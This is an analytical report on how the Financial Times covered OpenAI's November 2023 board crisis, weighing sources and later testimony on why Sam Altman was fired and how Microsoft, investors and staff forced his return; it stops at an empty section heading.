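# The Financial Times on the OpenAI Board Crisis of November 2023

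## OpenAI, its board and the FT's coverage

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were giving up their seats. The Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper, covered the affair largely as a test of OpenAI's unusual legal structure, which was meant to protect the company from commercial pressure.

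The following account is based on two FT stories that The Irish Times reprinted under the FT's copyright. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, of 21 November 2023, is a news story from the middle of the crisis. *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*, of 23 November, reconstructs the weekend after the firing.

### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders, who included Altman and Elon Musk, wanted to benefit humanity by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work. They announced funding pledges of $1 billion and, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. They had badly underestimated the cost of computing power. Only about $130 million of the pledged money arrived,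 according to OpenAI's own figures in The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

In March 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower multiple. But The Economist reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

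Besides capping investors' returns, OpenAI's terms limited their control. The directors of the charity OpenAI, Inc., the "nonprofit board" in this story, controlled the capped-profit company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter, its public statement of mission, came ahead of their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

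Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It had put in $1 billion in 2019 and committed about $13 billion by late 2023, a good part of it as cloud computing rather than cash. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law-journal study of AI start-ups, describes Microsoft as the minority owner of the operating company at the bottom of the corporate chain. Its stake differed from ordinary shares in that it gave Microsoft a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered an agreed part of its investment.

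Despite investing so much, Microsoft had no seat on the board, and neither did the venture capital firms. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quoted Karen Brenner of New York University's business school, who found it odd that the people supplying so much capital had no formal voice in how the company used it. Confino reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing one minute before the public did, while The Economist reported that he learned a few minutes before Altman. Either way, he heard too late to object. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% that day.

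The charity's bylaws of January 2016 made so sudden a dismissal possible. They let a majority of directors add or remove board members by written consent, without a formal meeting or any warning to the colleague being removed. The directors therefore chose their own successors and answered to nobody outside the board. This gave them formal control, the legal right to make the decision, but no protection against people who could make the decision so damaging that they had to reverse it. Confino noted during the crisis that Microsoft could withhold the computing power on which OpenAI ran.

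OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation in which investors hold conventional stock since 28 October 2025. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission.

### The directors

On the morning of 17 November the nonprofit board had six members, a small number for a company reportedly worth more than $80 billion. Three were founders who still worked at OpenAI. Altman, then 38, had run the start-up incubator Y Combinator before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was the only researcher of the three and had co-written a founding paper of deep learning, the technique behind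 modern AI. Earlier in 2023 he had become co-head of an OpenAI group studying how to control AI systems more capable than people.

The other three directors came from outside OpenAI and held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been chief technology officer of Facebook. Fan and Nguyen consider his chatbot platform, Poe, a competitor to OpenAI, a description he has resisted. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had joined the board in 2021. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since 2018. The FT's reconstruction in The Irish Times identifies Toner and McCauley as adherents of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement treats advanced AI as a grave risk.

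OpenAI (2023) described the majority of its board as independent in its statement on the day of the firing. Most of the four directors left by then were independent, but only three of the six who had held seats that morning were.

The board had also been larger. Fan and Nguyen found nine directors in the charity's tax filing for 2022, which contradicts The Economist's statement that the number was down to six that year. The three departures came in 2023:

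- Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March. He was a director of Microsoft too and had co-founded another AI company, Inflection. His stated reason, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023), was that he meant to invest in companies that could use OpenAI's software.
- Shivon Zilis, whom Newsday identified as an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, left the same month.
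- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left in July to run for president.

Nobody had filled the empty seats by November, so a majority now took four votes out of six instead of five out of nine. Sutskever and the three outside directors had exactly four. If just two of the departed members had stayed, those four votes would not have been enough on their own.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

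Times are those of San Francisco unless another zone appears.

- Friday 17 November: On a video call at noon the four directors told Altman that they were dismissing him, and minutes later they announced it, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned within hours.
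- Saturday 18 November: Investors, with Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital in the lead, pressed for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo, which Fortune (2023) reported, that "malfeasance" was not the cause of the firing.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman came back to OpenAI's headquarters while talks went on about reinstating him. Late that night the directors instead named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive.
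- Monday 20 November: With a Microsoft job offer open to Altman, Brockman and any colleague who wished to follow, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had by the end of the day signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman, was among them.
- Tuesday 21 November: Negotiations continued. At 10:03 pm OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board: Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo.
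- Wednesday 22 November: It was already Wednesday on the US east coast, where Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, had the news out at 1:51 am Eastern time. Many accounts date the agreement to this day for that reason.

*Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported that Altman formally resumed the post a week later, on 29 November. In messages to the company, Altman and Taylor said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board, which it had lacked throughout the crisis.

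### The FT's two stories and their sources

The account below does not cover the FT's editorial line because the FT's web pages and its editorials and opinion columns on the crisis were unavailable. The text of The Irish Times' first-day report, *OpenAI fires co-founder and chief executive Sam Altman*, was also unavailable, and it is unclear whether the FT supplied that report.

The FT's news story of 21 November describes a stalemate in which the directors were refusing to resign, investors were looking into legal action and nobody knew who would be running OpenAI the next day. Some of the reporting near the end comes from Bloomberg, the financial news agency, and is not independent confirmation by the FT. Bloomberg's journalists had seen a memo in which Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, told staff of "intense discussions" about reuniting the company, and they had their own sources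 on the investors' campaign.

The 23 November reconstruction covers a longer period, from Thursday night, when Sutskever told Altman to expect a call with the board, to the agreement on Tuesday. It was probably a Monday article with a new ending. The opening still describes a crisis that "threatens to tear apart" OpenAI, and only a few paragraphs near the end cover Altman's return. This makes the article better evidence, since the FT's reporters seem to have written most of their account of the weekend before they knew who had won.

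No director explains the firing on the record in either story. The FT relied on unnamed sources for what happened in private, and they were not all in a position to know the same things.

Investors are cited most often, especially in the reconstruction. They knew first-hand how they had heard the news, how angry they were and what they were asking their lawyers. They were poor witnesses to the board's reasons because, by the FT's own account, no one had given them any. They also had a great deal of money in the company, and many were working to bring Altman back. Their forecasts show the problem with relying on them. Some of those pushing for his return expected a deal by late Saturday, and on Sunday some investors were treating one as almost a foregone conclusion, but that night the directors appointed Shear. In the news story, a person at a venture fund said that legal action could come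 the next day, which is decent evidence that the funds were discussing it but weak evidence that they would take it.

According to the FT's reconstruction, the directors had two options on Sunday. They could hold to their decision and risk the collapse of OpenAI, and with it the goal of building safe AI, or they could compromise with Altman and keep that goal alive. The source for this passage is an investor, though it reads like a view from inside the boardroom. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo may have seen the choice quite differently.

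The two stories cite far fewer people close to the board, though these sources matter more on the question of motive. The reconstruction in The Irish Times cites just one, "someone with direct knowledge of the OpenAI board's thinking", who told the FT that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. That could describe a director, a lawyer or an adviser. Whoever it was knew the board's reasoning and may also have wanted to see it in a good light. In the news story in The Irish Times, a person with direct knowledge of the talks between staff and directors said that the board was prepared to find out whether employees would really quit. Someone that close to the talks could know what each side was telling the other, but it is harder to say whether the directors meant it. They settled the day the story appeared.

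The loosest label is "people familiar with" the company or the situation, which would cover employees, former employees and many of their friends. The FT cited such people on the strains caused by OpenAI's rapid growth, including disagreement over whether Altman was moving too fast, and on the pressure staff put on Sutskever to change sides. These insiders could see quarrels and moods within the company but may not have known why four directors voted as they did. The FT's reporters acknowledged that it was still unclear what had brought matters to a head.

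On 29 April 2024 the FT announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT would show users attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links, and OpenAI would use FT journalism to improve its models. The FT had bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise for all its employees earlier that year. Lightcap, whose memo had circulated at OpenAI on the Saturday of the crisis, spoke for the company. *Microsoft-backed OpenAI and FT ink latest media tie-up* (Christy, Nair and Soni, 2024) reported that the two sides did not disclose the financial terms. OpenAI had recently signed similar deals with other news organisations, including the Associated Press. The agreement came five months after the November 2023 coverage, so it is no reason to discount the two stories. It does bear on FT reporting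 about OpenAI since April 2024, because the newspaper now has a commercial tie to the company.

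## Why the board fired Altman

In public, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this was hindering the board in its responsibilities (Fortune, 2023). They gave no examples. Two other explanations soon circulated, that the directors thought Altman was moving too fast to be safe, and that they objected to the businesses he was building on the side. The FT had some evidence for all three. Far more has come out since, much of it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which several of the people involved testified.

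### Trust in Altman's word

In the reconstruction in The Irish Times, the FT's source on the board's thinking said "there was no one big problem", but the directors "couldn't believe what Sam told them". If that is right, the board had no hidden scandal to reveal, which may be why investors never got a clear reason. It does not explain why the board acted so quickly, since directors who gradually lose faith in a chief executive can usually take a few weeks to arrange a departure.

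Brad Lightcap's memo to staff that Saturday was milder still. The chief operating officer ruled out malfeasance and attributed the firing to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The FT's reporters thought he was giving the directors an equal share of the blame. His wording could describe a chief executive who had misled the board or one who had merely kept it poorly informed. Lightcap was not a director, and Bloomberg reported that by Sunday he was among the executives pushing for a new board. His memo is useful evidence that management knew of no fraud, but much weaker evidence on whether Altman had lied.

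Helen Toner gave the first long account from a director in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). PYMNTS quoted her as saying "We just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", almost the same words the FT's source had used six months earlier. The FT had evidently reported the board's reasoning accurately, though the two remarks may not be independent, since the source could have been repeating what Toner said at the time.

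Toner also gave examples. The first three below appear in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, which reproduces part of the interview, and the last appears in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a written summary.

- The directors learned from Twitter in November 2022 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund, while he was presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
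- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.
- After Toner published a research paper that he disliked, he lied to other directors in order to push her off the board.

A second former director has supported the complaint about ChatGPT. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without telling the directors. Zilis had left the board months before the firing and had no part in it. But she works for Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and is the mother of four of his children.

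The story of Toner's paper is less clear. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever said he had found it a strange thing for a director to publish, and close to "obviously inappropriate". He remembered it as praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it. So Altman was not alone in wanting her to go, and there was an ordinary reason to want it. Toner alleges that Altman lied to the other directors while trying to remove her, and Sutskever's answers neither confirm nor refute that.

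Toner again gave cumulative reasons for the firing in video testimony at the 2026 trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman testified on 12 May and rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. The jury found against Musk later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn from charity to business.

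### Sutskever's memo and his reversal

Sutskever was the most visible of the four directors in the FT's coverage. He summoned Altman on the Thursday night, joined the three outside directors on the call dismissing him, and told staff on Sunday night about Emmett Shear's appointment. The FT's news story in The Irish Times reported that by the end of Monday, after a weekend of pressure from employees, Sutskever had apologised on social media for his part in the firing and signed the staff letter.

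The FT's two stories begin Sutskever's part in the firing on Thursday night, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A series of departures in 2023 created that majority. This partly explains why the board acted in November, a question the FT's reporters had left open.

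Sutskever then talked to Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo about Altman's conduct, and one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in an email designed to disappear, because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He believed the right response was to dismiss Altman.

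According to his deposition, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for a year, but he compiled the memo after the other directors asked for it. Republic World's *OpenAI showdown* went further, reporting that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence.

The New Yorker published more about these documents in April 2026, describing a dossier of about 70 pages. Sutskever had also written a separate memo criticising Greg Brockman, which may explain the difference in length. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on memos by several OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, and found in them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei, who left OpenAI years before the firing and co-founded Anthropic, is now Altman's competitor, but his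 complaints show that distrust of Altman extended beyond the people who voted him out.

Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed weaknesses in his 52-page memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati was also the source of the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had attributed it to Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

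Some of the complaints were also open to interpretation. Altman allegedly lied by telling Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, but he could have been a manager avoiding an argument rather than deceiving them. Sutskever had a personal stake in the episode and believed Altman had undermined him. Another complaint was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected the conditions Amodei set when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, which is a criticism of indecision more than of dishonesty.

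Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the accusations on the memo's first page had been his view at the time, though he called the process "rushed" and blamed this on the board's inexperience. His testimony does not support reading his public apology in 2023 as an admission that the firing had been baseless. At the trial, Ortutay and O'Brien reported, he said that he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal either way, and he denied having worried that weekend about losing his equity. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive.

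### Murati's complaints

The FT's account left out how much Murati had contributed to the case against Altman. It called her "a close Altman lieutenant" and reported that she alone had been tipped off about the firing, because she would be taking over his job. Readers in 2023 would naturally have taken her for a loyal deputy who learned of the plan at the last moment. But she had supplied much of the raw material for Sutskever's memo, including screenshots of texts between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. In one section of the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for her feedback. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo and, according to Republic World, testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her.

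Murati's recorded testimony, played in court in May 2026, supports the substance of the complaints. Khaleej Times quoted her concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She said he had created chaos, set executives against each other and undermined her as technology chief.

Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors afterwards to justify the firing more fully. Someone can document a boss's faults for the board without wanting the board to remove him, particularly without warning or a plan. Toner took a less charitable view. She testified that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind blew without realising that she herself decided its direction, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

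Much of the chief scientist's memo relied on one colleague, who did not support its conclusion. This was a serious weakness in the board's evidence, even though the memo looked like a chief scientist's case backed by many documents.

### The law firm's review

The agreement that brought Altman back also led to an investigation. Bret Taylor updated the message he and Altman had published on Altman's return to say that he and Larry Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board.

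OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had fired Altman because they had lost trust in him. It found that they had acted within their discretion and had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems, without foreseeing that it would destabilise OpenAI. But it also found that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

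That last phrase is weaker than it sounds, because a board can replace a chief executive without being forced to, and WilmerHale accepted that this one had broad discretion. OpenAI also did not explain in the summary what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust, or whether WilmerHale believed he had lied, which were the two things outsiders most wanted to know.

A full report might have answered them. WilmerHale's lawyers submitted their report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), but OpenAI published only a summary. The New Yorker later reported that many employees and executives had expected OpenAI to release a written report. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, an account that someone involved disputed. The summary came from a committee of directors who had joined OpenAI under the deal for Altman's return.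 Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the review to judge its integrity. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers, after reviewing 30,000 documents, concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

### Safety and speed

The FT's account gave readers good reason to suspect a dispute over safety. It contrasted an impetuous Altman with a more deliberative Sutskever, who publicly emphasized the dangers of AI. Sutskever had written that the superhuman systems his research group was trying to control "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The FT also reported that two other directors had ties to effective altruism and that people inside OpenAI disagreed over how fast Altman was moving.

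All this shows that some people at OpenAI were worried about speed, but not that the directors fired Altman over it. The FT presented that only as a possibility, writing "if this was one cause".

Within hours of his appointment, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that it supported him in commercialising OpenAI's models. He had just spoken to the directors about taking the job, so he was well placed to know what they were telling people. If they had wanted the company to move more slowly, they would surely have told him. But he denied only a *specific* disagreement, and he needed to calm staff and customers. He was also promising an investigation into the firing, which suggests that he did not yet know all the facts.

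According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm found more broadly that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in publishing that finding, but Toner, who had no such interest, has described the reasons similarly, as a matter of honesty and oversight. The parts of Sutskever's memo that Eddy went through with him were mostly about how Altman treated his executives.

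Another possible reason emerged on 22 November, when Reuters reported that shortly before the firing, staff had warned the board about Q*, a project to improve AI's mathematical reasoning. Toner's examples do not include this warning, and the law firm's finding on safety and pace counts against this explanation.

### The chip company and other ventures

Altman had extensive outside interests. The FT's news story listed a nuclear venture, a cryptocurrency project, and attempts to start a device company and a chip business. The FT's reconstruction added that he had been trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for the chip company, which would make the processors OpenAI's models need. Details of the plan became public only that weekend. The FT saw a potential conflict of interest because OpenAI might become a major customer of a company in which its own chief executive had a stake.

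Others also addressed Altman's conflicts of interest. Satya Nadella said during the crisis that Altman could keep his side projects while at Microsoft, but that they would have to "work through the governance aspects". In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) raised concerns that he might have used OpenAI to increase the value of other companies he held stakes in. It asked for a briefing on how OpenAI's audit committee handled such conflicts and for documents going back to 2015.

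There is little evidence, though, that the board fired Altman over the chip company. The FT reported the plan and the conflict of interest but cited no source who said the directors had acted because of them. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever and his allies objected to Altman's use of OpenAI's name in his fundraising, which may have added to the ill feeling. But Toner did not mention the chip company among the examples she gave in 2024. Her closest example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, where she complained that Altman had concealed his ownership while claiming to have no financial interest. The board could have managed a conflict he had declared, but concealing it gave the directors another reason not to believe him.

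### Falsehoods about safety reviews

Lost trust is by far the best supported of the three explanations. The directors gave this reason on the day they fired Altman, and the FT's source repeated it that week. Toner and Sutskever have both given it under oath, and OpenAI, which had good reason to prefer a version kinder to Altman, published a review that reached the same conclusion. The evidence establishes that the directors did not believe Altman, but it is less conclusive about how justified they were.

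However, their distrust was partly connected to safety, because some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety checks. Toner argued that inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes made it practically impossible for the board to know how well they were working. Outside directors who meet a few times a year cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on what the chief executive tells them, and this board's main duty was to the safety mission. On this reading, Toner's account is compatible with the review's finding, because a director could truthfully tell WilmerHale that no particular product had alarmed her and still believe that she could not do her job on safety while Altman was in charge.

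The directors would probably have fired Altman even if none of the alleged lies had touched on safety, since so many of the complaints were about office politics, the startup fund and Toner's board seat. Safety concerns made the distrust matter more, but there is little sign that they caused it.

The most concrete safety allegation concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced that November, needed review by the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Murati testified Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip this review. She said she did not believe he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same incident under a heading about Altman lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer.

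Murati gave first-hand evidence on this point under oath, but it concerns what Altman told an executive, whereas Toner complained about what he told the board. Sutskever's account was second-hand. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, and said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He never asked Kwon, who worked at the same company and could have told him what the lawyers had advised.

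## How Microsoft, investors and staff reversed the decision

The directors had formal control of OpenAI, so Microsoft, the venture investors and the staff could not reinstate Altman themselves. But these opponents could make the decision too damaging to uphold by withdrawing labour, money or computing power, which would leave the directors in charge of a company with few resources.

Microsoft had a few formal rights. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found a June 2019 OpenAI memo on Microsoft's first investment. Because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the partners' money, it had an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. GeekWire's examples do not include dismissing the chief executive, and Microsoft fought the firing by other means.

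### Microsoft's offer

The court documents suggest Nadella had slightly more notice of the firing than the press reported at the time. According to GeekWire, Murati called him and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

Microsoft's most obvious leverage was the computing power that OpenAI ran on. Nadella did not threaten in public to cut it off, and doing so would have hurt Microsoft's own customers, who he was trying to reassure would keep their services. Instead, he offered OpenAI's employees jobs at Microsoft.

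At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", without saying what it was. That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft therefore had the alternative ready a full day before the directors appointed Shear, although the FT's reconstruction in The Irish Times presents the hiring of Altman as a "bombshell" at the end of the weekend, after the talks had failed.

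Around midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The FT reported that the offer extended to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. The FT, quoted in The Week's *Inside Sam Altman's 'extraordinary firing' from OpenAI*, expected Microsoft to gain from hiring two founders with a "broad and dedicated following among staff". Robison (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, pointed to a more immediate motive, as the stock market was about to open and Microsoft's shares were at risk.

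In interviews on Monday, Nadella said he could not tell who would be running OpenAI the next morning, but he would back Altman whether Altman returned there or worked at Microsoft. Microsoft would benefit either way, he said, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Irish Times. This apparently neutral position left the directors with no good option, because Altman would have a leadership role in either case and Nadella was not offering to help them keep their staff without him.

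Nadella was less relaxed than he appeared. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI. In a deposition that GeekWire quoted, he said hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if "all these people leave and they go to our competition".

Nadella described the weekend again in court on 11 May 2026, telling the jury that he considered OpenAI "amateur city" during the attempt to remove Altman. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported his view that a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. When he spoke to board members, he could not get clear reasons from them, and he thought there might have been some "jealousies". He had wanted to "hang on to the band" and stop Altman and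 Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

Microsoft was a defendant in the case, accused by Musk of helping OpenAI abandon its charitable purpose. Nadella therefore had a reason to present his company as a surprised partner rather than the power behind OpenAI. Musk's lawyer confronted him with his remark on a podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in AI if OpenAI had imploded. Even on his interpretation, the remark shows why Microsoft was in a strong position, since it could survive a collapse that the directors had to avoid to fulfil their purpose.

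### The investors' campaign

Thrive Capital led the venture firms. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, cited a Bloomberg report that Tiger Global was also involved, and the business magazine Raconteur adds Sequoia Capital. The firms could fund a competitor or refuse to give OpenAI more money, a serious problem for a company with such large computing bills, but they could not take back what it had already spent.

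Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, was among the prominent backers who said publicly that they would fund any new AI company Altman started. The FT's reporters thought this made mass departures more likely. The offers came before Microsoft's, so by the middle of the weekend employees could already imagine working for Altman elsewhere. By Monday afternoon Khosla was calling on Shear to quit.

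The crisis also worried potential investors. Ibrahim Ajami, head of ventures at an arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, told the FT that the chaos showed why it was "very difficult to underwrite these companies today". Mubadala had no money in OpenAI, but it had a partnership with Microsoft.

Investors were also exploring legal action, but this was a weaker threat. The FT's source at a venture fund did not specify what kind, and any fund that sued would have had a difficult case to make. Raconteur describes the directors' legal duty as being to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", and the investors had agreed to those terms. A fund might have argued that the directors were also damaging the mission, or hoped that the prospect of a lawsuit would frighten the four directors into settling. The dispute ended before any court considered the matter.

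### The staff letter and its numbers

Employees began to resist on Friday, the day of the firing. They asked pointed questions at an afternoon meeting, and by night several senior researchers had resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of others had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. On Saturday, an investor told the FT, "Everyone was in, but no one was working". Altman posted that evening that he loved the OpenAI team, and staff, including some top executives, replied with heart emojis.

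On Monday, employees told the directors in a letter that the board had "undermined our mission and company" by the way it fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director. They said they would leave "imminently" for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever signed the letter. Murati was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

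News outlets gave several different totals:

- Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* had an early count of about 500, besides Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap.
- Gordon put the number at 700.
- Daily Maverick (2023), a South African news site, had 743 out of 770.
- The FT had 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday.

The figures differ mainly because people kept signing all day, so each count depended on when a reporter last checked. Some outlets also rounded. Daily Maverick published its figure of 743 almost a week later, but the columnist had probably picked up a slightly earlier count. The "more than 700" in the Irish Times' *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI’s chief executive* (2023), a New York Times story, is the size of the workforce, nearly all of whom had signed.

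The FT's total is the best of these counts because the FT gave a time for it and attributed it to people with direct knowledge. By that count, only 23 employees had not signed. Even the early count of 500 was about two-thirds of the company.

A threat by a whole workforce to resign is usually hard to believe, because hundreds of people cannot easily find good jobs in the same week and those who leave a start-up often give up shares they have not yet earned. Microsoft's offer dealt with the first problem by letting everyone move together and keep working for Altman. It could also have dealt with the second, because the $25 billion estimate included the cost of matching employees' pay and unvested equity.

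OpenAI's staff could also find work elsewhere. An investor told the FT that rivals were "crawling all over" them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, invited OpenAI's researchers to send him their CVs and offered to match their salaries. Customers also wanted alternatives in case OpenAI failed, and the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere saw more interest from businesses.

Signing the letter was much easier than changing jobs, and nobody found out how many signatories would have left. Altman later told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee". By then, the researchers who had resigned on Friday had returned.

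### Why so many employees signed

Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had financial reasons to sign. Before the firing, Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares. Employees of a private company can rarely sell their shares, so this was a chance for some of them to turn paper wealth into cash. The firing put the sale in doubt, and Altman's return was the most likely way to save it. Even an employee who cared little for Altman could have signed for that reason alone.

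The letter also became harder to refuse as more employees signed it. OpenAI's equity was worth something only if most of the researchers stayed, so each new signature made it riskier to be left behind. Signing carried little risk, because the signatories would keep their jobs and shares if Altman came back and had an offer from Microsoft if he did not. Anyone who held out might soon be working for a chief executive who knew they had not supported his return.

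The 97% signature rate is strong evidence that employees thought OpenAI was in danger without Altman, but much weaker evidence that they trusted him. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, even though they had given the board its most detailed complaints about his honesty.

### The board's resistance

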